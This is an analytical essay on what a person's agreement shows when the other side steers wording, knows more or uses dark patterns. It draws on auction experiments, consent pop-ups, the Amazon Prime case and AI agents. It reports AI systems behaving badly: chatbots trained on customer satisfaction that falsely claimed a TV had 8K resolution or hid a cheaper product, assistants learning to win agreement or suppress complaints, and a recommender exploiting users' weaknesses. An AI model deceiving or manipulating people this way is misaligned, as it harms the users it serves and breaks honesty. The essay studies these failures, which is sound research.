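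An assistant could steer people without anyone intending it. Suppose it can word an offer in 20 ways. A woman would accept a good deal under any given wording 80% of the time and a bad deal 20% of the time, and her reaction to each wording is independent of the others. If developers train the assistant to get agreement, it may learn to pick whichever wording works. A good deal almost always has one. For a bad deal, the chance that at least one wording works is:

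1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The woman would accept nearly every deal, good or bad, so an observer would learn almost nothing from her yes. If the wording had been picked at random, her yes would have raised the observer's estimate that the deal was good from 50% to 80%. Experiments would be needed to find out how closely real assistants could approach this extreme. Developers could reduce the danger by having someone else write the question, or by making the assistant choose the wording without regard to its effect.

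Kumar thinks that one round of agreement followed by action is too simple a picture of consent. He suggests that respecting someone also means giving her ways to object after she agrees, room to change her mind, and time to realise things she could not have anticipated.

These opportunities can help a great deal. If a woman has a 20% chance each month of noticing that an arrangement is bad for her, she has a 93% chance of noticing within a year. But if the assistant also writes the monthly summary she reads, and the summary's reassuring tone cuts her chance of noticing to 2% a month, her chance over the year falls to about 22%.

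A chance to object helps less when the harm is permanent. She can cancel a subscription in its third month, but she may not be able to recover money that the assistant has already spent. The arrangement may also have changed what she wants, as raising a child changed Holt. Kumar's suggestions therefore seem most useful when people can reverse a decision and someone other than the assistant tells them how things are going.

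A commenter on Kumar's post pointed out that powerful people find it hard to avoid flatterers even when they dislike flattery, because flatterers learn to disguise their flattery. Similarly, if developers judge an assistant by how few users complain, it may learn to discourage complaints without fixing their causes.

Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce differences in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, although he does not believe that anyone can remove them completely. Another commenter would want a superintelligence devoted to a person's good to keep that person away from dangers too complex for them to judge, even without their consent. It would do what the person would agree to if they were as intelligent as it was. This replaces the person's consent with an estimate of what a better-informed version of them would choose, so the machine must again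 infer values. Kumar was very wary of the paternalism in a similar suggestion.

Unequal power can also make an agreement objectionable even when nobody has misunderstood anything. In *The limits of consent*, Rees and Ichikawa argue that people can wrong each other even with consent, and that many wrongs involving imbalances of power are hard to explain in terms of consent. An employee who agrees to a relationship with her boss may know exactly what she is agreeing to, but agree partly for the sake of her career.

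### Moving a woman's savings

Suppose a woman has $20,000 in an account that pays 1% a year. Her assistant could move it to an account that pays 4% but locks the money up for twelve months. She would earn an extra $600, but if she needed the money early, she would have to borrow at a cost of $2,000.

An assistant built on value learning estimates whether the move is good for her. From her records, it puts the chance that she will need the money at 10%:

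$600 − (10% × $2,000) = +$400

It moves the money. But she is planning to leave her job in the spring and has told nobody, so the chance is really 50%:

$600 − (50% × $2,000) = −$400

An assistant built on informed consent explains the offer to her and waits for an answer. It doesn't need to know about her job, because she does and can refuse without giving a reason. This is a large advantage, since people know much about their own plans that isn't recorded anywhere. But the assistant still has to infer whether she understands that she won't be able to use the money, and each month she leaves its message unread costs her about $50.

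| | Value learning | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant must know | How likely she is to need the money, how she feels about risk, and what else matters to her | Whether she wants the move and understands it, and which details she would care about |
| When it acts | When it expects the move to serve her values | When it is confident enough that she has consented |
| How it fails | It misses something that she knows, such as her plan to resign | It mistakes a careless yes for an informed one, steers her answer, or waits too long |

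A good value learner would often ask her too, as the robot in Russell's assistance game might, but the two assistants use her answer differently. Suppose she says no, but the value learner is still 99% sure that moving the money would serve her values, even allowing for how much she likes to decide for herself. The value learner treats her refusal as evidence, decides that other evidence outweighs it, and moves the money, while the consent-based assistant leaves the money where it is.

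That makes the consent-based assistant the better choice for her savings, because a wrong transfer could cost far more than a few months of lost interest. It would do worse if a thief emptied her account while she slept, unless she had already allowed it to freeze the account in an emergency.

The consent-based assistant can still steer her. It could truthfully describe the same move by asking whether she would like to earn an extra $600 or whether she would like to lock up $20,000 for a year. She also depends on its explanations, and *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) treats even making an AI's answers informative or accurate as an unsolved problem.

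### Testing which inference is easier

Researchers could compare the two inferences by studying volunteers with real savings to move. For each volunteer, one AI model would use the same records and conversations to predict both which account would best serve her values and whether she gave informed consent when she accepted an offer.

An independent adviser could score the predictions about consent by first asking each volunteer what would happen if she needed the money in March. The adviser would then explain the offer in full and let her change her mind. Her consent would count as informed if she had answered correctly before the explanation and still agreed after it.

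Predictions about values are harder to score than predictions about consent. The adviser could spend an hour going through her plans with her and then ask which account suits her best, but this assumes that a considered choice shows her values, which is one of the things in dispute. The test for consent has a milder form of this problem, because it assumes that her final yes shows what she wants. But the researchers can check her understanding of the lock against the terms of the account. Even if the model made both kinds of error equally often, developers would probably detect its errors about consent more easily.

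The researchers should also train the model to win agreement, then let it write the offer for half of the volunteers while the adviser writes it for the rest. If the model needed far fewer examples to beat guessing on consent than on values in both groups, that would be good evidence that informed consent is easier to learn. If the advantage appeared only when the adviser wrote the offer, developers who relied on consent would have to stop their assistants from wording their own requests.

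## What a yes shows when the other side knows more

A salesman may know how often a product breaks, while the customer sees only the box. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows relevant facts that the other does not. A seller can create this asymmetry by lying, as when he winds back a car's odometer, but he can also mislead a buyer by keeping quiet or by choosing which true facts she sees.

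### A company that only its owner can value

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, asked people to imagine buying a company. It is worth *v* dollars a share to its owner, where *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer would run it better, so it is worth 1.5*v* to her. Only the owner knows *v*. The buyer makes a single offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least *v*.

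Unless the company is worthless, some price would benefit both sides. If *v* is 40, for example, the company is worth $60 to the buyer, and both would gain from a sale at $50. But the buyer has to choose her price without knowing *v*. Suppose she offers $60 for each of 100 companies whose values are spread evenly over the range.

| Value to the owner | Number of companies | Owner's answer | Average result for the buyer |
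|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | 40 | Yes | Loses $30 |
| $40 to $60 | 20 | Yes | Gains $15 |
| $60 to $100 | 40 | No | Misses a gain of $60 |

The 60 companies she gets are worth an average of $30 to their owners:

(1.5 × $30) − $60 = −$15

She loses $15 a share on average, although nobody lied to her. If she offers any amount *b* up to $100, the companies she gets are worth an average of *b*/2 to their owners and 0.75*b* to her, so she loses an average of a quarter of what she pays and would do best to offer nothing.

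Before the owner answers, an observer should give the buyer a 60% chance of gaining at a price of $60, because she gains whenever *v* is above 40. If the owner says yes, that chance falls to one in three. Owners accept only 20 of the 60 deals that would be good for her, but all 40 of the bad ones:

(60 to 40) × (33% ÷ 100%) = 1 to 2, or 33%

The agreement is therefore evidence that the deal is bad for the buyer. It is also excellent evidence that the deal is good for the owner, who knows what he is giving up and gains $30 on average. Together they are $15 better off on average, so an economist could correctly infer that the sale created value, but not that both sides gained.

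The buyer's offer shows that she would rather have a company drawn at random from all 100, which would be worth $75 to her on average, than keep $60. But that isn't what she bought, just as the woman who paid for a 40,000-mile car got one with 140,000 miles.

Unequal information does not always have this effect. In another version of the exercise, the company is worth $30 more to the buyer than to the owner, whatever *v* is. If she offers $30, the owner accepts when *v* is 30 or less, and the company is then worth between $30 and $60 to her. She never loses, and she gains $15 on average when he accepts. The owner has the same information advantage as before, but now even a poor company is worth much more to her than to him. An observer interpreting an agreement has to know how each side's gain depends on the hidden fact, as well as who knows that fact.

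### How people bid

Most people make offers that lose money. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that over 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered something in the version where the best offer is nothing, and that most offered between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only slightly. People typically reason that the company is worth $50 to its owner on average, and therefore $75 to them, so any price in between should benefit both. They forget that the owner will turn them down if the company is worth more to the owner than they offer.

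Practice helps few people. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students made the same decision 20 times for money, and saw after each round what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end. Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf, in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, think variable results are partly why. A buyer who keeps offering $60 makes a profit on a third of her purchases, so a run of luck can easily persuade her that $60 is a good price.

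One explanation is that people misjudge the owner. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, propose that people correctly predict how often others will agree, but underestimate how far agreement depends on what those others know. At the extreme, a buyer knows that an offer of *b* succeeds *b*% of the time, but thinks that the company is worth $75 to her on average whenever it does. She then expects a gain of:

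*b*% × ($75 − *b*)

This is highest at $37.50, so she makes an offer where a fully rational buyer would make none.

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2007) tested this explanation by removing the owner. Their subjects made a bid and picked one of 100 face-down cards numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card's number, they paid it and received one and a half times that number. Average bids still ranged from $29 to $39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. These bids are close to $37.50, even though there was no owner for the subjects to misjudge.

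When Charness and Levin instead presented a simplified version of the game as a choice among lotteries with stated chances, about 80% of people made the best choice. People can evaluate a gamble once someone has worked out the chances for them, but they seem to have trouble asking beforehand what they would learn if their offer succeeded. So a buyer can understand every rule of a deal and agree to it freely without considering what she could infer from the seller's acceptance.

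### An honest test designed by the seller

Sellers often offer buyers samples, demonstrations and free trials, and they decide what form these take. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a person can gain from that decision when he can't lie and the person he wants to persuade reasons perfectly. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same figures apply to a shop.

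Suppose 30% of the shop's products would suit a customer, nobody knows which, and she will buy one if she is at least 50% sure it suits her. If she learns nothing, she never buys. If the shop lets her test each product thoroughly, she buys 30% of the time. The shop can sell more with a test that passes every suitable product and three in seven of the unsuitable ones.

| Out of 100 products | Pass | Fail |
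|---|---|---|
| Suit her | 30 | 0 |
| Do not suit her | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 products that pass would suit her, so a pass makes her exactly 50% sure that a product suits her, and she buys. The shop makes a sale 60% of the time, twice as often as with a thorough test. The shop reports every result truthfully, and she knows how the test works and why the shop chose it.

A car dealer might do something similar by choosing a flat, quiet route for test drives. Every car in good condition does well on it, and so do many cars that would struggle on a hill.

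The customer has made no mistake, but her yes is weak evidence that a product suits her. It raises the probability from 30% to 50%, while her no shows for certain that the product would not have suited her. Refusals were the weaker evidence under Buchanan's test of unanimous agreement, but they are the stronger evidence here because the shop has arranged for her to refuse only when she is certain that the product would not suit her.

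At 50%, buying is worth no more to her on average than leaving, because the gains from products that suit her only offset the losses from those that do not. All the benefit of the extra information therefore goes to the shop. With a thorough test, she would have bought the 30 suitable products and none of the others.

A more cautious customer gets better evidence. If she insists on being 75% sure, the shop can let through only 10 unsuitable products with the 30 suitable ones, and it sells 40% of the time. In a model of the courtroom example, Robertson found that a prosecutor benefits from this kind of persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting an innocent person, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion. Similarly, a shop that designed its test for a customer who needs to be 50% sure would sell nothing to one who needs to be 75% sure.

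The result assumes that the shop cannot hide or distort what the test finds. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the shop instead publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which findings to prove to the customer. But if the shop can secretly run an easier test than the one it announced, a sensible customer will trust a pass less. Kamenica and Gentzkow's figure of 60% is therefore best read as what a shop can achieve when customers have good reason to believe it.

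### Chatbots trained on satisfied customers

Developers who train a sales chatbot on how customers feel at the end of a conversation can unintentionally teach it to mislead them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated online shop. A customer chooses among three products of the same type, such as televisions. Each has a price and eight features, which the chatbot can see but the customer has to ask about. She has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

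Liang and colleagues scored each outcome by what they call true utility:

- If she buys nothing, she scores 0.
- If she buys something that does not meet her requirement, she scores −1.
- If it does meet her requirement, her score is the lowest price of any product that meets it, divided by the price she paid.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Two have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. The cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77. The third costs $1,010, and the shop doesn't list its resolution. A chatbot trained with RLHF told the customer that the third also had 8K resolution, and she bought it.

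During training, a larger language model stood in for the customers. It read conversations with chatbots at two shops and picked the service it found more satisfying. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten scenarios. It chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time.

As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average true utility of −0.71. Its customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop, and at least 71% of them must have bought something that did not meet their requirement, since no outcome scores below −1.

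Liang and colleagues address this by collecting ratings later. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as a television arriving without 8K resolution, before the rater judges the service. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising expectations. The same chatbot trained this way reached a true utility of 0.18. It still reached 0.12 when its own small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

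They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, each trained on a different kind of rating. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the returns gave the regret rate.

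| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two groups were about equally satisfied before they knew how their purchases had turned out. With the chatbot trained on later ratings, satisfied customers tended to be those who had done well. With the other chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant relation between first ratings and how well customers had done. A first rating of 4 out of 5 was therefore evidence of a good purchase with one chatbot and almost no evidence with the other, though customers might have said the same things to both.

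The study shows less about people's values than the name "true utility" suggests. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers told them what to want. That made it easy to tell who had done badly, but a real customer who ends up with a 4K television may find that she never needed 8K. The chatbots also ran on small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are far weaker than the assistants people use today. A stronger assistant might make fewer crude false claims, or more convincing ones. If its developers collected ratings before anyone knew the outcome, they would still be rewarding it for what customers hoped to get.

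Training a chatbot on later ratings did not remove every reason for it to mislead. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on later ratings told her only about the $950 one, and she bought it. It does what she asked for, so she would probably rate it well unless she learned about the cheaper one. Like the woman who bought a sedan because she thought the hatchback had gone, she was mistaken about her alternatives rather than the product. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters the outcomes for all the products, which deals with this problem, but a real customer rarely finds out about the products she didn't buy.

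### Agents that bargain for people

When an AI agent buys and sells for someone, that person may never see the offers it turned down. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 volunteers each got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

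Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, which did not count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants did not know this until they had answered a survey about the results of all four.

The stronger agents got better terms. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are 12 to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

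People did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

Neither result shows that the weaker agent made no difference to people. An average of 4 can come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, such as a 1 and a 7. And with only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with about 40% to almost 80% of people preferring Opus. But if employees had reliably noticed that they were getting worse prices, Haiku's deals should have scored as less fair to the people it represented, and Anthropic detected no difference in their satisfaction.

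A weak agent's agreement can still show that a person gained. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30, selling it for $38 left him better off than keeping it, but he can't learn from the sale that he missed another $27. He doesn't know that his agent is weak, which puts him in a worse position than Juan, who at least knew that he urgently needed Pedro's horse.

Telling the agent to bargain harder didn't detectably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less.

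One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic thought a human would probably not have made this purchase, but found it uncanny how accurately the agent had modelled his taste. Owning the first snowboard was good evidence that he liked that model, but poor evidence that he wanted another. The agent did not know he already had one, and he could easily have stopped the purchase if it had asked him. Even an agent that is wholly on a person's side can therefore agree to a bad deal because the person knows something it does not.

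Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with self-selected participants. It designed the market, employs everyone who took part, and sells the model that did better. The stakes were small, and the traders were colleagues, one of whom asked his agent to be nice. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Anthropic also warns that its price estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. An outside team would have to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on the figure of 12 to 13%, but nothing in the design obviously explains the direction of the effect.

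### Whether buyers allow for their ignorance

Those who think consent shows what a person values can reply that buyers know sellers have more information and take this into account. A woman who suspects that a car has hidden faults offers less for it, so the price she agrees to already reflects her suspicion.

This works in the version of the company sale where the company is always worth $30 more to the buyer than to the seller, because she cannot lose money by offering $30. In the version where it is worth 50% more to her, the only safe offer is zero. A buyer who allows for her ignorance there loses no money, but she misses every deal that would have benefited both sides. If all buyers were this careful, there would be very few agreements, though observers could trust the ones they saw.

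Most people in the experiments were not careful enough. A defender may answer that students in a laboratory are a poor guide to people who trade for a living. Charness and Levin cite a study in which experienced bidders mostly avoided the mistake in roles they knew, though often made it in unfamiliar ones. Thaler reports that managers of construction firms did no better than students in a laboratory auction, although their firms regularly bid for contracts. The researchers suspected that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade that did not apply in the laboratory.

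The evidence from large firms is mixed too. Thaler describes two analyses of oil companies' bids for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. One found that the companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases. The other made different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the companies made profits, but that 12 of 18 would have made more if they had bid less. These were auctions, so the winners mainly overlooked information in their rivals' estimates rather than something the seller knew. Still, if companies that employ geologists can overbid, a person buying her second car has little reason to trust that she has allowed enough for what she doesn't know.

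The buyer at the shop with the honest test makes no mistakes and allows for everything, including the shop's motives, yet she gains nothing on average from buying. So this care can keep her from being worse off than if she had stayed at home without making her yes strong evidence that a product suits her.

Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study could have doubted what the chatbot told them, and some may have, but those with the chatbot trained on early ratings still ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Anthropic's employees had even less reason for doubt, because they did not know that some agents were weaker. A person can more easily allow for facts she knows she is missing, such as the state of a gearbox, than for a comparison she has never thought to make.

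### Returns, warranties and reputation

The other reply is that markets can make up for unequal information. The simplest way is a right to return goods. Suppose the buyer in the company sale offers $60 and can have her money back once she learns *v*. Over 100 offers, she returns the 40 companies that would have lost her money and keeps the 20 on which she gains $15, so she makes $300 instead of losing $900.

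Returns let her decide again with better information. She gains in only one out of three purchases, but her decision to keep the company shows that she gains. An observer who can see both decisions should rely on the second. Similarly, developers would learn more from which products customers kept than from how customers felt at the end of a chat. A shop that has to pay for returns also has a reason to stop its chatbot from falsely promising 8K resolution.

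But a customer returns a product only if she knows something is wrong with it. The woman with the $950 dishwasher would keep it, and a buyer who never learns that someone wound back her odometer would keep the car. The man who sold his bicycle for $38 would have no reason to ask for it back unless somebody told him about the $65.

A warranty can help even before the sale, because offering one is cheaper for an honest seller of good products. Suppose a new gearbox costs $2,000, and a dealer knows whether a car has a 5% or a 50% chance of needing one within a year. Promising to pay for it would cost him $100 on average for the good car and $1,000 for the bad one. If buyers will pay $300 extra for the promise, he gains by making it for the good car and loses by making it for the bad one. His offer then tells the buyer which kind of car she is looking at. (The figures are invented.)

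A similar promise would let the company sale go ahead. The buyer could agree to pay 1.25*v* once an accountant has established *v*. Both sides would then gain a quarter of *v*, whatever it turned out to be. Like a warranty, this agreement works only if someone can check the relevant fact. An accountant can often value a company, and anyone can look up the resolution of a television. But no one can easily check whether a product that passed the shop's test suits a particular customer, so a warranty against faults would not help her much if it doesn't.

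Reputation depends on what customers have found out by the time they give a rating. In Liang and colleagues' study, the misleading chatbot first scored 3.74 and the honest one 3.69. Once customers knew the outcome, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71. Shoppers could have avoided the misleading chatbot if a website had published the later ratings. But many websites ask for a rating as soon as a chat ends, and such ratings would not protect customers from a chatbot that had learned to please them in the short term.

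In Project Deal, waiting would not have been enough to reveal the difference between the two models' deals, because the employees saw the final prices and still rated the deals as equally fair. Anthropic could see the difference because it had sold the same things several times with different agents. Ordinary customers can't compare parallel markets, but a consumer organisation could make the same test purchases through many agents and publish the prices, much as some already do when they test washing machines.

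The replies are therefore strongest when a customer discovers a fault soon after the sale, and weak when she gets exactly what she agreed to and never learns what else she could have had.

### Trying the remedies on real purchases

Researchers could test how far the replies hold by giving several thousand people money to spend at an online shop and letting them keep whatever they did not spend. They would randomly assign each person to a chatbot trained on early ratings or one trained on later ratings. Half of each group would read a plain explanation of how their chatbot was trained. The researchers would then offer free returns to half of those who read it and half of those who did not.

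After a month, an independent adviser would show each shopper the full details and prices of everything she could have bought, including products she turned down. The adviser would then let her exchange her purchase for any of them, or for cash, at the original prices. A purchase would count as good if she kept it, and a rejected product would count as a missed good deal if she now took it. People tend to keep what they already have, so the adviser should first take the purchase back from some shoppers and ask them to choose again.

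The researchers could then compare how often shoppers had accepted good deals and bad ones. If those who read about the chatbot's training turned down many more bad deals and only a few more good ones, buyers can allow for what they don't know once someone warns them. If the warning made no difference, defenders of agreement would have to rely on the right to return goods. Free returns would have worked if shoppers who had them ended the month with purchases they still wanted after talking to the adviser. That right would not be enough if they had happily kept their dishwashers for a month but exchanged them as soon as they saw the $770 one.

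## What a yes shows after manipulation

A shopper who knows about the $770 dishwasher may still buy the $950 one if the salesman makes her feel cheap for asking about the cheaper one. She has all the facts, but he has changed how she decides. Manipulation is influence that works on how a person decides or what she wants without giving her better reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, so they also disagree about which sales tactics count.

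### Three definitions and a water filter

Robert Noggle, an American philosopher, surveyed definitions of manipulation for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and sorts them into three kinds. They treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of force or serious threats.

Suppose a salesman visits a woman at home to sell her a $900 water filter. The table shows how each definition applies to four things he might do.

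| What the salesman does | Bypasses her reason? | Tricks her? | Pressures her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her a genuine laboratory report of lead in her tap water | No | No | No |
| Copies her posture and way of speaking, so that she warms to him without noticing why | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Runs a current through a glass of her water, so that metal from his own probe turns it brown | No | Yes | No |
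| Sits in her kitchen for three hours, saying truthfully that he needs one more sale to keep his job | No | No | Yes |

All three definitions count the laboratory report as persuasion. If manipulation means bypassing reason, then influence that works through her own thinking is persuasion. This definition correctly counts the copied posture as manipulation, but it wrongly counts the brown water as persuasion, because she thinks about what she sees and draws a sensible conclusion.

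If manipulation is trickery, the salesman manipulates her when he tries to give her a belief, desire or emotion that he considers faulty. Noggle has defended a definition of this kind. It covers the brown water, and it would also cover making her terrified of lead when he is not. But it doesn't cover the three hours in the kitchen, since she knows what he is doing and why. The pressure definition does, because he is making refusal unpleasant in a way that has nothing to do with the filter.

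To judge what her yes shows, an observer needs to know how each tactic changed the mix of good and bad deals she accepts, not which of these definitions is right. He can't always infer that change from whether the tactic was manipulative. A plumber might play the brown-water trick only in houses with lead pipes. Most of the filters he sold would then be good buys, but the observer would learn that from the plumber's choice of houses, not from his customers' agreement. And a neighbour who sincerely but wrongly praises the filter may talk her into a bad deal without manipulating her.

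### From 80% to 53%

Suppose half of all deals are good, and a buyer accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Her yes raises an observer's estimate that a deal is good from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a seller's tactics raise the share of bad deals she accepts to 70%, without changing the share of good deals she accepts. Over 100 deals, the results are as follows.

| | Without the tactics | With the tactics |
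|---|---|---|
| Good deals she accepts | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Bad deals she accepts | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Chance that a deal she accepts is good | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 40 ÷ 75 = 53% |
| Chance that a deal she refuses is good | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% |

An observer who doesn't know about the tactics still infers from her yes that a deal has an 80% chance of being good. He therefore expects 15 of her 75 purchases to be bad, but 35 are. Her refusals also mislead him, because she now turns down so few bad deals that 40% of the deals she refuses are good.

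He might notice that she now accepts 75 deals in 100 instead of 50, but this could make his estimate worse. If he assumes that she judges deals as she always did, then the more she buys under the seller's influence, the better he will think the offers are. Judging as she did before, she would accept 75 deals in 100 if about 92 of them were good, so he would conclude that a deal she accepts has a 98% chance of being good.

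### One point for every yes

Suppose a developer trains a sales assistant by giving it a point whenever a buyer accepts a deal. The assistant offers one buyer 50 good deals and 50 bad ones. Without manipulation, she accepts 40 of the good deals and 10 of the bad ones, so the assistant scores 50, and 40 of the 50 points it could still win would come from bad deals. If it explained every deal so well that she accepted all the good ones and none of the bad ones, it would still score 50. If it found a tactic that made her accept everything, it would score 100, but her yes would show nothing about whether a deal was good.

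This can happen without anyone intending it, as with Kumar's babysitter. An assistant that chooses what to offer can also raise its score by dropping the bad deals, which would earn it 80 points from 100 offers. That would help her, but the assistant would score even higher if it also used the tactics.

Gorman and Armstrong found a similar drift in their simulated video service, which rewarded the recommender for completed views. One version started with information about users' preferences but not their weaknesses. At first it chose videos that suited them fairly well, but as it learned from what they finished, it relied more on their weaknesses, and they became worse off. A version that started with information about only their weaknesses improved as it learned their preferences. Both moved towards the same result, which left users worse off overall.

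### Consent pop-ups

Chatbots can get people to agree by making false claims about products, and a web page can do it by moving a button. European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before tracking them for advertising, and many sites ask for it with ready-made pop-ups. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the pop-ups on 680 popular UK sites. Half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting.

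Researchers tested eight consent pop-up designs on 40 people in the United States. A browser extension showed each person 32 pop-ups during ordinary browsing, and the researchers asked participants to answer according to their preferences. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page.

The difference between the two designs proves that design influenced people's answers, but it doesn't show which design distorted them. A prominent "reject all" button might have led some people to refuse tracking they did not mind. Participants gave better evidence afterwards, when the researchers showed them a chart of their own answers. Twenty-five said their answers fell short of their ideal settings, though 11 of these somewhat agreed that the two matched. They most often blamed the interface, and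 some felt the pop-up had forced them to accept.

If someone accepts because she falsely believes she has no alternative, and the designer hid the refuse button to make her believe that, the designer has tricked her. If she knows she can refuse but can't face another page, the design has pressured her. Other participants feared that the site would break, or didn't know what their ideal settings were. So the experiment shows some manipulation, but not that it accounts for all 22 points.

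Information also changed people's answers. Listing the companies that would receive their data lowered consent by 20 points, and listing the purposes lowered it by 9. These drops look like persuasion, since both lists give people relevant facts. But showing both lists lowered consent by only 12 points, less than the list of companies alone, so layout probably mattered too.

Designers can have a much larger effect by ticking the boxes in advance. Nouwens and colleagues report an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which this raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. If the two groups were alike, fewer than one in 500 of the people who accepted with ticked boxes would have ticked them themselves, so their acceptance is almost no evidence that they wanted tracking. But an empty box is also poor evidence that someone objects to tracking, because leaving a box as it is takes no effort, whether it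 starts ticked or empty.

Nouwens's sample was small, but Utz's team tested more than 80,000 users, so sample size is not a good reason to dismiss the general finding. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the EU's data protection law, reports that these larger experiments also found strong effects from highlighting and from the notice's position on the screen. It also describes another team that inspected 300 consent notices on news sites and found manipulative designs in 297.

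### Subscriptions

Researchers call such designs dark patterns. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines them as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for users to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested some dark patterns by offering people a subscription to identity theft protection. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and told them so at the end.

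People shown the most aggressive designs were about four times as likely to subscribe as people shown a plain offer. So of every 100 people who subscribed under those designs, about 75 would not have subscribed if shown a plain offer.

Some of those 75 never made a choice. According to the law school's account, the designs tricked many people into signing up inadvertently. Like the buyer who clicked on the wrong car, a person who does not know that she has subscribed has not shown a preference. Others may have understood the offer and given in, which shows only that they preferred subscribing to the trouble of refusing. The experiment is strong evidence of manipulation under the trickery definition, but the fourfold increase includes both people who chose under its influence and people who did not choose at all.

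Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues report in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* that opponents of regulation say motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. One of Nouwens's 40 participants did reject every pop-up, however many clicks it took. But most of the others missed their ideal settings, and since they were mainly young, university-educated and recruited through a computer science mailing list, it seems unlikely that most people manage better.

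In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about its Prime subscription. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused it of enrolling millions of people without their consent and knowingly making it hard for them to cancel. According to Fortune (2025), the FTC alleged that checkout buttons that completed a purchase did not clearly indicate that they also enrolled the customer in Prime. It also alleged that customers had to get through several pages of options to cancel, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad" after Homer's epic.

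If the allegations are true, a customer who used such a button to buy a kettle did not say yes to Prime. Another customer, who saw a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping", did have a choice, but the label left out that she was turning down a paid subscription. A third gave up halfway through cancelling, which showed that she preferred paying for another month to clicking through more cancellation pages. An economist would be wrong to count any of them as a satisfied subscriber, for a different reason in each case.

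Amazon did not admit wrongdoing (Reuters, *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers*, 2025), so the settlement does not establish how many people the company misled. The settlement includes $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, including both people who never meant to join and people who were slow to cancel. Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Future sign-ups should therefore be better evidence of who wants Prime.

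### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

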